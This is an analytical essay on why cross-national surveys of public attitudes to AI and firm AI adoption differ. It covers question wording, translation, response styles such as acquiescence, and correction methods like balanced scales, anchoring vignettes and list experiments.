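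Gallup also drafted a question on whether AI makes people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. It prompted more discussion than the other general questions, and many people refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee and was proud of it, but he was uneasy about jobs and afraid that AI might kill people. A British participant was worried for people starting their careers but not personally. Others distinguished what AI does now from what it may become. Gallup dropped the choice in favour of its separate yes/no questions. The interviews covered only 48 people, so they can show that such reactions occur but not how common they are.

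Gallup chooses the named tools country by country, which makes the question easier to understand but may make the answers harder to compare. A list that suits India may include products that nobody in Colombia uses, so a common list would confuse some respondents. With local lists, respondents in different countries are judging different products. If one country's list includes a popular domestic chatbot and another's includes a foreign one in the middle of a scandal, the gap in worry will partly reflect the products. Lists also affect who counts as having heard of AI, since a person may recognise "ChatGPT" but not "artificial intelligence". Gallup says it will watch whether the definition produces comparable answers. The direct test would be to read a common list to a random half of each national sample and the local list to the other half. The difference between the halves would measure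 the effect of the list in that country.

### Either/or questions and separate questions

Ambivalent people are the ones whom question format affects most. Suppose that a share *a* of a country's adults feel only excited about AI, *b* only nervous, *c* both, and *d* neither. Separate questions, which Ipsos and Gallup use, give

excited = a + c and nervous = b + c

An either/or question with a middle option, such as Pew's, gives roughly

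more excited = a, more concerned = b, equally both = c + d

because people with strong mixed feelings and people with hardly any feelings both end up in the middle. Two invented countries show what follows.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only excited / only nervous / both / neither | 10 / 20 / 20 / 50 | 10 / 20 / 60 / 10 |
| Separate questions: excited | 30% | 70% |
| Separate questions: nervous | 40% | 80% |
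| Either/or: more excited / more concerned / equally both | 10% / 20% / 70% | 10% / 20% / 70% |

The countries differ by 40 points on excitement when the questions are asked separately, but their results are identical on the either/or question. Both results are correct, because Y has many more people who feel strongly in both directions and X has more who don't care. Nervousness leads excitement by 10 points in each country with either format, because *c* drops out when one figure is subtracted from the other.

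In Pew's survey, 45% of Swedes and 49% of Indonesians chose "equally concerned and excited", but they may have meant different things by it. If those Swedes are mostly indifferent and those Indonesians mostly feel both, much of Ipsos's 40-point gap between the two countries would appear even without mistranslation. Ipsos could check this by publishing how many people in each country agreed with both statements, which would show how many feel both, neither, only excitement or only concern.

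Question format can also change a survey's overall result. Pew concluded from its 2025 survey that the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country (quoted in Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*). In Gallup's first results from the separate questions, published in September 2026 and covering 37 countries, negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). The surveys covered different countries at different times, and Gallup skips people who have not heard of AI, so format is one reason among several for the difference. Separate questions can also show both feelings rising at once, as when Ipsos recorded more people seeing benefits in AI and more people nervous about it (52%) in the same year.

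The effect of question wording is easier to see in American polls, because the country and language are the same. The table uses three from 2026, two from Roser's collection and one from YouGov (2026).

| Poll | Positive | Middle option | Negative | Positive, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: more excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% | 15% |
| YouGov, March: effects on society | 16% | 27% | 47% | 25% |
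| Quinnipiac, March: more good or more harm | 34% | none | 55% | 38% |

The positive share runs from 9% to 34%. The polls still differ when people who chose the middle option are left out, which suggests that those people lean differently from the ones who take a side. In the March poll without a middle option, the positive share is 18 points higher than in the March poll with one, while the negative share is only 8 points higher. This is only a hint that ambivalent Americans lean towards "more good" when they have to choose, because Quinnipiac polled by telephone and YouGov online, and their questions differed. If the same is true elsewhere, removing the middle option would raise the positive share most in the countries with the most ambivalent people, such as South Korea, where 61% chose Pew's middle answer.

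Roser concludes that all five surveys he collected found more Americans negative than positive about AI. American policymakers can therefore rely on the direction of opinion, but the size of the gap depends on the question.

### Wording and the measurement of AI use by firms

These problems also affect factual questions, such as whether a firm uses AI. Surveys of workers show higher use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms showed the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains why.

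Until October 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The European survey, which Eurostat coordinates across 32 countries, asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organising the business, so the American question missed most uses.

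| Measure | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| US, early 2025: AI in producing goods or services | about 7% |
| EU average: AI in production only | about 4% |
| US, late 2025: AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| US, after November 2025: AI in any business function | 17% |
| US, early 2025: prediction for any purpose, from the European pattern | 34% |

On the narrow question that allows a comparison, only Austria and Sweden had higher rates of AI use among firms than the United States. In November 2025, the Census Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" in its question, which raised the measured rate from about 10% to 17% almost at once. Early papers had already cited the old figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

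The new wording closed only part of the gap to 34%. Applied to the 10% rate of October 2025, the European pattern would predict 45%. The economists ruled out one explanation, the European survey's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees, because dropping those firms hardly changes the American rate. They think the list of eight technologies matters, since a manager who says no to "AI" may say yes to "speech recognition". Two Census supplements with longer lists found higher rates. Alternatively, American firms may use AI differently from European ones, in which case 34% was the wrong target. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms use AI. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the higher rate in such surveys to how the responses are weighted.

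The rewording also affected some kinds of firm more than others. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the Census data by firm size. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, a rise of 18 points against 7 for all firms. The 18-point rise includes some months of real growth. Even so, large firms probably have more marketing and finance departments that the old question could miss, so the same rewording would raise the measured rate more in a country with many large firms, which is a form of differential bias.

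Since 19 October 2026, following a presidential order, the Census question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Its examples have also changed, from "machine learning" and "voice recognition" to phrases like "virtual SI agents for customer service". If the rate jumps or drops, analysts won't be able to tell whether the new name or the new examples caused it. The survey goes to 200,000 businesses at a time, so sending the old wording to a random tenth of them would settle the matter at little expense.

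### Experiments on language

Researchers can isolate the effect of language by randomly assigning bilingual people to answer the same questionnaire in one of their two languages. Any difference between the groups beyond sampling error then comes from the language. Two such experiments found an effect, though neither asked about AI. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-Language Questionnaires in Cross-National Research Obscure National Differences?*, gave students in a range of countries a questionnaire in either English or their own language. Answers differed less between countries when the questionnaire was in English. Surveying everyone in English would therefore avoid translation but shrink real differences. Pérez and Tavits (2017), in *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, randomly assigned Estonian-Russian bilinguals to be interviewed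 in one of the two languages. Those interviewed in Estonian, which has no obligatory future tense, gave more support to policies that pay off later.

Experiments on bilinguals may also give misleading results for people who speak only one language, especially on questions about feelings. *Quantitative Evaluation Approach for Translation of Perceptual Soundscape Attributes* (2022) notes, in connection with Thai words for describing sounds, that emotion words often feel different in a second language, and that the difference depends on how well a person speaks it. It also describes an alternative that AI pollsters could copy, in which people rate several candidate translations numerically. A Portuguese team that did this was able to see where usage differs between Portugal and Brazil, two countries that a pollster might serve with one questionnaire.

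Split-sample tests give random halves of one population different wordings in the same language. They provide the clearest effect sizes, though again on topics other than AI. Rugg (1941), in *Experiments in Wording Questions*, reported that 54% of Americans would "forbid" speeches against democracy and 75% would "not allow" them, a 21-point difference between logically equivalent phrases. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American academic study, the share of respondents in the 1980s who thought the country spent too little was roughly 40 points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare".

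Points are awkward to carry from one survey to another, because a change of wording moves a 50% result further than a 90% one. Standard deviations travel better. Assume that attitudes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that people agree when their attitude passes some threshold, which the wording sets. The shift in the threshold is then

δ = Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For "forbid" and "not allow", δ is 0.67 − 0.10, or 0.57 standard deviations. For "welfare" it is a little over 1. Near 50%, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves a result by about 4 points.

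### A reasonable allowance for one emotion item

A professional translation of "excited" should shift answers less than replacing "not allow" with "forbid", a change survey researchers remember because Rugg found such a large effect. It should still shift them somewhat, because many languages have no exact equivalent of the word. A typical shift of 0.2 standard deviations from answers to the English wording, about a third of Rugg's effect, seems a fair assumption, but it is a judgement that pollsters could replace with a measurement by running split-sample tests of rival translations.

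A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is 8 points near the middle of the scale. When both countries answered in translation, the two shifts combine to √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28 standard deviations, which is about 11 points, and double that would not be surprising. The allowance can be much smaller between countries that share a language. Asking about several emotions also helps, because shifts in different words partly cancel. With three independent shifts, 0.2 falls to about 0.12, though any effect of the term for AI would remain because it appears in every item. Gallup could compare worry about AI with its World Poll question on whether people felt worry for much of the previous day, which would remove some of the effect of the word for worry. The comparison would also help to check whether high worry about AI in Egypt and Palestine partly reflects how people there feel about everything, a possibility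 Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell raised with Gault.

The gap between Indonesia and Sweden on Ipsos's excitement item is 1.06 standard deviations. For translation to produce all of it, the difference between the Indonesian and Swedish wording would have to shift answers about as much as replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" does. The gap between China and the United States is larger, at 1.39. If the Chinese wording were easier to agree with by 0.2 standard deviations, the comparable Chinese figure would be 77% instead of 83%, and the 50-point gap with the United States would shrink to 44 points. At 0.4, the figure would be 71% and the gap 38 points. A 10-point gap between two countries that answered in different languages could disappear.

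## Habits in using answer scales

Two people who feel the same about AI can answer the same question differently, even in the same language, because one agrees with statements more readily than the other. Survey researchers call a person's habitual way of using an answer scale, regardless of the topic, a response style. Ipsos's 2026 results look like an example. In India, 79% of respondents agreed that AI products and services make them excited, compared with 47% in Japan. But 63% of Indians also agreed that these products make them nervous, compared with 31% of Japanese. The gap is 32 points on both statements, so either Indians feel more strongly about AI in both directions or they agree more readily with survey statements in general.

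### A small model of four habits

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. People with an extreme response style favour the ends of the scale, such as "strongly agree", and people with a midpoint style favour "neither agree nor disagree". The review *Response Styles in Survey Research* lists eight styles, most of them variations on these three. The reference-group effect occurs when people rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so the same answer can mean different things in different countries.

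A simple model shows what each habit does to a published percentage:

**answer = attitude + style**

Suppose attitudes to AI in a country follow a normal distribution, and the average person is half a standard deviation on the favourable side of neutral. People with none of the habits answer "neither" when their attitude is within 0.25 standard deviations of neutral, "agree" or "disagree" when it is between 0.25 and 1.5 away, and "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" when it is further than that. The first row of the table shows their answers. The other rows show how the same people, with the same attitudes, would answer if they had one of the habits.

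| Habit | Strongly agree | Agree, including strongly | Neither | Disagree, including strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Acquiescence: people answer as if 0.25 more favourable | 23% | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Extreme: "strongly" starts at 1.0 instead of 1.5 | 31% | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Midpoint: "neither" reaches out to 0.75 | 16% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Reference group: people subtract half the national average | 11% | 50% | 19% | 31% |

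In the table, acquiescence adds 9 points to the share who agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick estimated a close figure, around 10%, in 1999. An extreme style nearly doubles the share who strongly agree but does not change the total who agree, so the total is safer to compare between countries. A midpoint style moves people from both sides to the middle and can make a country with quite definite opinions look indifferent.

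The size of the reference-group effect depends on the attitudes themselves. If people subtract a share w of their national average before answering, a true gap G between two countries appears in the data as

reported gap = (1 − w) × G

At w = 0.5 the gap halves, and at w = 1 it disappears. Self-comparison can therefore hide a difference between countries, but it can't reverse one unless people compare themselves with a group more extreme than their own country's average.

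### Which countries agree more, and how steadily

Much of the evidence on who agrees most comes from business and marketing research. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises her 2006 comparison of 26 countries. People in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Respondents in Japan agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong agreed at a middling rate, seldom disagreed, avoided the ends of the scale and often chose the middle. India and Malaysia showed the opposite pattern on nearly all of these measures.

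Countries can differ greatly in how people use answer scales. *Response Scales Across Countries* (Chumney and Hayes, 2021), a study for the payroll company ADP, analysed how employees in 25 countries rated 30 statements about work. The share of statements the average employee agreed with ranged from 35% in Japan to 78% in Mexico. Among people who gave the same answer to all 30 statements, 1,124 agreed or strongly agreed and only 107 disagreed or strongly disagreed. Every statement was positive, though, so part of the 43-point gap may reflect Mexicans being happier at work.

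To show that answering habits affect ratings, researchers need something to check the ratings against. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* does this with marketing surveys from six European countries. Greeks, Italians and Spaniards agreed more and gave more extreme answers than the French, Germans and British, and the ratings did not match national consumer statistics or people's reported behaviour. This mismatch is better evidence of a habit than a difference in ratings alone, although reported behaviour also comes from survey answers.

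Studies differ on how stable country differences in acquiescence are. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, describe Smith's 2004 comparison of seven large surveys, each covering at least 34 countries. He combined answers to unrelated statements into an acquiescence score for each country, and the scores from different surveys mostly correlated between 0.5 and 0.7. That would make acquiescence a fairly stable national trait. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, compared country averages on scales measuring, for example, anxiety, self-esteem, commitment to an employer and fairness at work. They found an average correlation of only 0.096, with a 95% range of 0.046 to 0.146, and called the effect small but systematic.

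The two results fit together better than they seem to. If country averages on any two scales correlate at r, then averages over two separate sets of k scales should correlate at

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.096, this gives 0.52 for ten scales in each set and 0.68 for twenty, which is Smith's range. So a habit can account for little of the difference in answers to any one question and still show up reliably in averages over many questions.

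Pollsters usually publish AI results one question at a time, so the smaller correlation, 0.096, matters more for them. Taken at face value, it means that shared habits account for about a tenth of the variance between countries on a typical scale, or 0.31 (the square root of 0.096) of the standard deviation. If the shares agreeing with a statement about AI had a standard deviation of 15 points across countries, habits would typically shift one country's result by about 5 points and the gap between two randomly chosen countries by about 7. Habits will shift the gap more when one of the countries is an outlier such as Japan. The true figure for AI may well be higher, since Fischer and colleagues cite work suggesting that people acquiesce more when a scale is ambiguous, and many respondents know little about AI.

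Applying a fixed correction to each country's scores would be a mistake, because people's answering habits change with the question format. Smith and colleagues studied acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, in 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. On agree/disagree scales, it was strongest where the culture favours harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. When people instead rated how much a described person resembled them, it was strongest where the culture favours self-reliance and consistency. Chumney and Hayes also note that studies conflict, with some finding clear differences in acquiescence or extreme answers between parts of the world and others finding hardly any, or differences in the opposite direction.

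Translation may explain some of what researchers record as habit. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, cite an experiment in which people rated the strength of answer labels numerically. "Good" scored 74 and "very good" 87 in English, but their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. Japanese respondents may therefore avoid the top of such a scale because its label is stronger, not out of habit.

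Acquiescence can also create a false link between a country's income and its people's attitudes. Smith and colleagues describe a 2005 study of ten countries, by Johnson and others, that found more acquiescence where national income was lower. An agree/disagree poll on AI would therefore tend to show more enthusiasm in poorer countries even if attitudes were the same everywhere. Gillespie and colleagues found a gap in that direction, with 57% trusting AI in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, though their respondents rated their willingness to trust, which may leave less room for acquiescence. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) raises a similar doubt about a published link between how modern a country is and how much love its people report.

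### Excitement minus nervousness

Readers can use Ipsos's pair of statements as a rough check for acquiescence without new data. Someone who agrees with everything will agree both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous. If this habit raises both results by the same number of points, subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous | Smallest possible overlap |
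|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 | 42% agreed with both |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 | 22% agreed with neither |
| China | 83% | 40% | +43 | 23% agreed with both |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 | 3% agreed with neither |

India's 32-point lead over Japan in excitement disappears, and both countries score +16. The Chinese and American results stay far apart. The last column is calculated from the totals. India's two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Indian respondents agreed with both statements.

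The same arithmetic can split a gap between two countries into parts. Assume that excitement and nervousness are opposite ends of one attitude and that a habit of agreeing raises both equally. Then

gap in excitement = attitude gap + habit gap

gap in nervousness = −attitude gap + habit gap

The attitude gap is half the difference between the two reported gaps, and the habit gap is half their sum. For India and Japan, both reported gaps are 32 points, so the attitude gap is 0 and the habit gap is 32. For China and the United States, the reported gaps are 50 and −24 points, so the attitude gap is 37 and the habit gap is 13. About three quarters of the 50-point gap in excitement therefore remains after removing the habit gap. The net scores of +43 and −31 are 74 points apart, but subtraction counts the attitude gap twice, so the figure to compare with 50 is 37.

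Repeating the calculation in standard deviations hardly changes the result. Differences in attitude account for 0.03 of the reported 0.88 gap between India and Japan, and 1.00 of the reported 1.39 gap between China and the United States.

Subtracting the share who feel nervous from the share who feel excited works less well if acquiescence converts a fixed share of the people who would otherwise not have agreed. The less popular statement then gains more points, and the difference between the two shrinks. If a fifth of the Indians who did not feel excited, and a fifth of those who did not feel nervous, agreed anyway, the true shares would be about 74% and 54%, and India's balance would be +20 instead of +16. The change is small, but it means that India's and Japan's balances match only to within several points.

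A more serious objection is that people can be both excited and nervous. Gallup found many such people in its test interviews, and an Indian programmer who uses AI every day and fears for her job could truthfully agree with both statements. If that explains the Indian figures, the 32 points that the calculation attributes to habit are a real difference in how strongly people feel, and subtracting them removes that difference from the results.

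Ipsos's two statements can't be used to separate acquiescence from sincere agreement because they don't contradict each other. Johnson and others (2005) counted people who agreed with both a statement and its opposite, which hardly anyone can do sincerely. Ipsos could show "AI products and services make me excited" to a random half of each national sample and "AI products and services do not excite me" to the other half. If the two shares who agree add up to more than 100%, the excess is acquiescence.

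Ipsos could also look at who agrees with both of its existing statements. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values and gender roles across Europe, reports that acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say, is more common among older people and people with little education. If the Indians who say they are both excited and nervous are mostly in those groups, acquiescence is the more likely explanation. If they are mostly frequent users of AI, they are more likely to be ambivalent. Acquiescence may also explain other odd results, such as a positive link between seeing AI as risky and supporting its military use.

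Pew's data lend some support to the subtraction. Pew asked an either/or question, so a habit of agreeing could not affect the answers. Poushter and colleagues found that 16% of people in both India and Japan were mainly excited, while 19% in India and 28% in Japan were mainly concerned. India's balance of excitement over concern is therefore 9 points higher than Japan's, far less than 32. Even the 9 points are uncertain, because 26% of Indians gave Pew no answer.

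This evidence doesn't support forecasting that Indians will, on balance, welcome AI much more warmly than Japanese people. Whether Indians will react more intensely, with more adoption and more protest, depends on how much of the 32 points reflects ambivalence. The Chinese lead over the United States is too large for acquiescence to explain, and Harzing's finding that Chinese respondents agree at only a middling rate is further evidence against that explanation.

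### Who says they understand AI

Surveys of self-rated knowledge about AI can rank the same countries in opposite orders. In Ipsos's survey, 89% of Indonesians and 48% of Japanese say that they understand AI well. When Poushter and colleagues asked how much people had heard or read about AI, 18% of Indonesians and 53% of Japanese said "a lot".

Ipsos's sample leans towards well-connected Indonesians, which explains some of the swing. In the extreme case, all its Indonesian respondents would resemble the 35% of the country's adults who are online almost constantly, and that group would include everyone who has heard a lot about AI. The share who have heard a lot would then be 18 ÷ 0.35, or 51%. Japan's share should stay at 53% or above in an online sample, because constant internet users have heard more about AI in every country Pew surveyed. The sample could therefore at most close the gap,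 and only on an assumption that is certainly too generous. Age doesn't explain Indonesia's lead either, because 28% of Indonesians under 35 have heard a lot about AI, compared with 39% of Japanese aged 50 and over.

The difference in the questions also matters, because someone who has heard only a little about AI may reasonably think they understand what it is. In Pew's data, 54% of Indonesians and 89% of Japanese have heard at least a little. Among well-connected Indonesians the figure could be close to 100%, so Ipsos's 89% for Indonesia is possible if nearly everyone who has heard of AI claims to understand it. But Ipsos's easier question should raise the Japanese figure too, yet fewer Japanese claim to understand AI than told Pew they had heard a lot about it.

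Self-comparison probably helps explain the Japanese figure. Someone in Tokyo who reads about AI every week is surrounded by people who do the same, and may call their own understanding ordinary. In Indonesia, 43% of adults have heard nothing about AI, so a person who uses a chatbot can feel like an expert. This effect alone would shrink Japan's lead but not reverse it. The reversal also depends on the sample and on Japanese respondents' reluctance to agree with statements of any kind.

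Answers to the paired statements about excitement and nervousness give a rough upper limit on acquiescence. Indians were more inclined to agree than Japanese people by at most 0.85 standard deviations. If Indonesians are as inclined to agree as Indians, which is only a guess, removing the whole difference lowers the Indonesian figure from 89% to about 65%. Indonesia would still be 17 points ahead of Japan. The sample, the question and self-comparison would have to account for that remaining gap, but the available data aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

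A government that wants to know how much its citizens understand about AI would do better to test them than to ask them to rate their own understanding. Pollsters can ask people which of several everyday products use AI, or whether a chatbot can confidently state something false. A quiz needs careful translation, but the score doesn't depend on how modest or agreeable the respondent is. Feelings such as excitement have no right answers, so researchers have to correct the ratings instead.

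### Correcting with opposite statements

The simplest remedy is a balanced scale, in which half the statements are favourable to AI and half unfavourable. The researcher reverses the answers to the unfavourable statements and averages all the answers. Acquiescence raises the score on the favourable half and lowers it on the unfavourable half, so it cancels out, as it does when nervousness is subtracted from excitement. The ATTARI-12, the German scale of attitudes to AI, has six statements of each kind for this reason.

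In *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) wrote a nine-item version for social surveys and dropped all the negative statements to keep it short. They tested it on 1,083 people in Germany and found little sign of midpoint responding, extreme responding or giving the same answer to every item. With only positive statements, they had no direct way to detect acquiescence. That may do little harm within one country, but if a pollster used the nine items in 30 countries, any difference in readiness to agree would look like a difference in enthusiasm for AI.

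Cancellation is also less exact in practice than in the arithmetic. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on a short personality test, points out that cancellation requires favourable and unfavourable statements to attract equal acquiescence. Acquiescence would also have to work the same way on sentences that contain a negation, which is unlikely. Balancing the statements does not correct for the other habits. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied consumers in 11 European Union countries and found that the distortion of a scale's score depends on the share of reversed items and on how far the average lies from the midpoint. The second condition fits the model above, because a habit of giving extreme answers pushes an average further in the direction it already leans.

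### Centring each person's answers

Researchers can also subtract each person's average answer from all of that person's answers, which removes a habit of rating everything high. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) did this with the 36 ratings, from 1 to 5, that each participant made. It then divided the results by the spread of that participant's ratings, which removes a habit of using the ends of the scale. The adjusted ratings still show which pieces of music a person rated higher than others.

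Applying the first step to the national percentages gives India and Japan the same scores, +8 for excitement and −8 for nervousness, even though the average of the two percentages is 71% in India and 39% in Japan.

A person's average answer may reflect real opinion as well as habit. If every statement in a survey praises AI, people who like AI will have high averages, and centring will remove the attitude the survey was meant to measure. Harzing and colleagues warn that standardising can delete true differences between countries, and note that other researchers recommend it only for questionnaires covering many separate subjects. Chumney and Hayes face this problem in their study of employees. They assume that engagement at work is universal and treat large national differences in average agreement as a habit to correct for, so a country whose workers really are happier would lose some of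 its lead. A pollster studying attitudes to AI could avoid the problem by adding ten or so statements on unrelated subjects and subtracting each person's average on those, though the interview would take longer.

### Estimating the habit as a separate factor

A statistical model can estimate acquiescence and attitude together. For person i and statement j,

answer = αⱼ + λⱼ × attitudeᵢ + styleᵢ + error

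Here αⱼ is the typical answer to the statement and λⱼ is the strength of its link to the attitude, positive for favourable statements and negative for unfavourable ones. The style term has the same sign for every statement. The software detects when people's answers run high on favourable and unfavourable statements alike and assigns that common part to style. Unlike simple averaging, the method does not need equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements, but it needs some of both or a set of unrelated statements. *Clusters of cultures* explains that when researchers leave the style term out, acquiescence inflates the typical answers and the attitude scores, and shifts one country's scale relative to another's.

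The model cannot distinguish a habit of agreeing from mixed feelings, because both raise the answers to opposing statements. It may also fail to correct individual scores, as *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* found for one common version of the method. Errors in individual scores can average out over a country, so this finding does not rule out the method for national averages, but it is a reason to compare its results with those of a simpler correction.

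### Making people choose

Forced choice prevents some of these habits instead of correcting for them afterwards. Harzing and colleagues tested it on 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 MBA students in 16 countries. They described a management problem, listed possible solutions and asked people to rank the best three. People who can choose only three options cannot agree with everything, and they have no scale on which to favour the ends or the middle. The researchers also lengthened ordinary rating scales from five points to seven. This reduced extreme and midpoint answers but, according to Harzing's summary, did very little about differences in the tendency to agree.

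People struggle to rank long lists, and Harzing and colleagues mention that rankings of 18 values have given unstable results. Ranking also gives only relative information. If a pollster asks people to rank five uses of AI by acceptability, the answers will show whether medical diagnosis comes ahead of policing in both Kenya and Canada, but not which country accepts AI more. A ministry deciding which use to introduce first needs only the order.

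Pew's question on excitement and concern forces a choice but also offers "equally concerned and excited", and a habit of choosing the midpoint can inflate that answer. In Japan, where Harzing found the most midpoint answers, 55% chose it. The shares recorded there as mainly excited or mainly concerned may therefore be too low, as in the midpoint row of the first table.

### Anchoring vignettes

Political scientists designed anchoring vignettes to deal with differences in the standards people apply. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate a few people described to them. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in these ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale.

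To measure understanding of AI, a pollster could describe Ana, who has heard the term on television but cannot say what it means; Ben, who uses a chatbot for letters and knows that it makes mistakes; and Carla, who can explain how engineers train a chatbot. Two hypothetical respondents rate all three people and themselves from 1 to 5.

| | Self | Ana | Ben | Carla | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
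| Respondent in Indonesia | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Level with Ben |
| Respondent in Japan | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Between Ben and Carla |

The Indonesian respondent gives the higher self-rating, but the Japanese respondent claims to understand more relative to the vignettes. With J vignettes, a self-rating can fall in 2J + 1 positions, from below the lowest vignette to above the highest, so three vignettes give seven positions. The researcher compares countries on these positions and ignores the raw ratings.

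The best-known application compares China and Mexico. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seven decades. The vignettes described people with problems such as a lack of clean water. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a person who cannot vote, thinks that no official cares and suffers in silence. After the correction, Mexicans had more say than Chinese.

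Psychologists have used the method to study personality, where national rankings are often hard to believe. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, asked people to rate themselves and 30 people described to them. Countries differed clearly in how often people chose the extremes and the middle of the scale for the same descriptions. Correcting for these differences changed the ranking of countries on conscientiousness.

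The vignette correction depends on two assumptions. People must use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes, and they must all understand each vignette as describing the same level of the quality being measured. The first assumption fails if modesty lowers only self-ratings, as it may well do in Japan. The second fails if respondents reading "uses a chatbot for letters" picture a professional in one country and a schoolchild in another. Some respondents also rate the vignettes in the wrong order or give them all the same number, and the researcher then has to decide how to place those respondents on the corrected scale.

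Vignettes are also expensive, since three for each of a dozen statements would add 36 questions, more than most pollsters can afford. King, Murray and colleagues reduced the cost with a model that estimates each country's standards from the part of its sample that answers the vignettes, then applies them to the rest. A pollster could start with the one or two statements that governments quote most and put the vignettes to a few hundred people in each country.

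## Social desirability and the list experiment

Unlike acquiescence, which shifts a person's answers to every question, social desirability bias shifts only the answers that could make the person look good or bad. A student who wrote an essay with a chatbot may tick "no" when the university asks about AI, while an office worker whose company has just announced an AI strategy may tick "yes" after opening the software once. If the student's situation is more common in one country and the office worker's in another, the difference in AI use that a survey finds between them will partly reflect what people are embarrassed to admit.

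### When people shade their answers

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that this kind of misreporting happens only when the respondent has an audience in mind, believes that it could learn the answer, believes that it prefers a particular answer, and expects bad consequences for giving a different one. The audience may be an interviewer, a spouse in the next room, an employer, the state or the respondent's own conscience. Blair and colleagues call the resulting error sensitivity bias, a wider term than social desirability bias because it also covers answers people give to stay safe.

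*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of misreporting and of methods to reduce it, groups the reasons for misreporting into three kinds. People may fear a material penalty, such as a fine or a lost job, they may worry about what others will think, or they may not want to admit something to themselves. Anonymity helps with the first two. It does little for a student who dislikes thinking of herself as a cheat, because answering truthfully still means admitting it to herself.

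The conditions give different predictions for different questions about AI.

| Who is answering | Audience | Answer the audience prefers | Cost of a different answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student whose teachers treat AI as cheating | Teachers and classmates | "I don't use it" | Discipline, shame | Under-reports use |
| An employee whose firm promotes AI | Managers | "I use it often" | Looking out of date | Over-reports use |
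| An adult whose government promotes AI | Interviewer, officials | "AI is good for the country" | Anything from disapproval to punishment | Over-reports enthusiasm |
| An adult in a country where opinion on AI is divided | Interviewer | Hard to guess | Slight | Small, in either direction |

The second row is a prediction. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, the economist Alex Imas said he would expect people to exaggerate their use of AI in workplaces that encourage it, but he had measured only students. Other workplaces discourage AI, and Imas became interested in the subject after hearing about employees who felt bad about using it because their managers disapproved.

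The size of the error depends on how many people could misreport. If a share π of people use AI and a share f of those users deny it, the survey understates use by πf. If a share g of the non-users claim to use it, the survey overstates use by (1 − π)g. Suppose 60% of people use AI in each of two countries. In one, a quarter of users deny it, and the survey records 45%. In the other, a quarter of non-users claim to use it, and the survey records 70%, a 25-point gap that comes entirely from misreporting.

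Both errors can also occur within a single country. If students hide their use and office workers exaggerate theirs, the national figure may be about right while the comparison between young and middle-aged people is badly wrong. Blair and colleagues note that the direction of the error can vary between respondents, although nearly all the researchers whose work they reviewed assumed it was the same for everyone.

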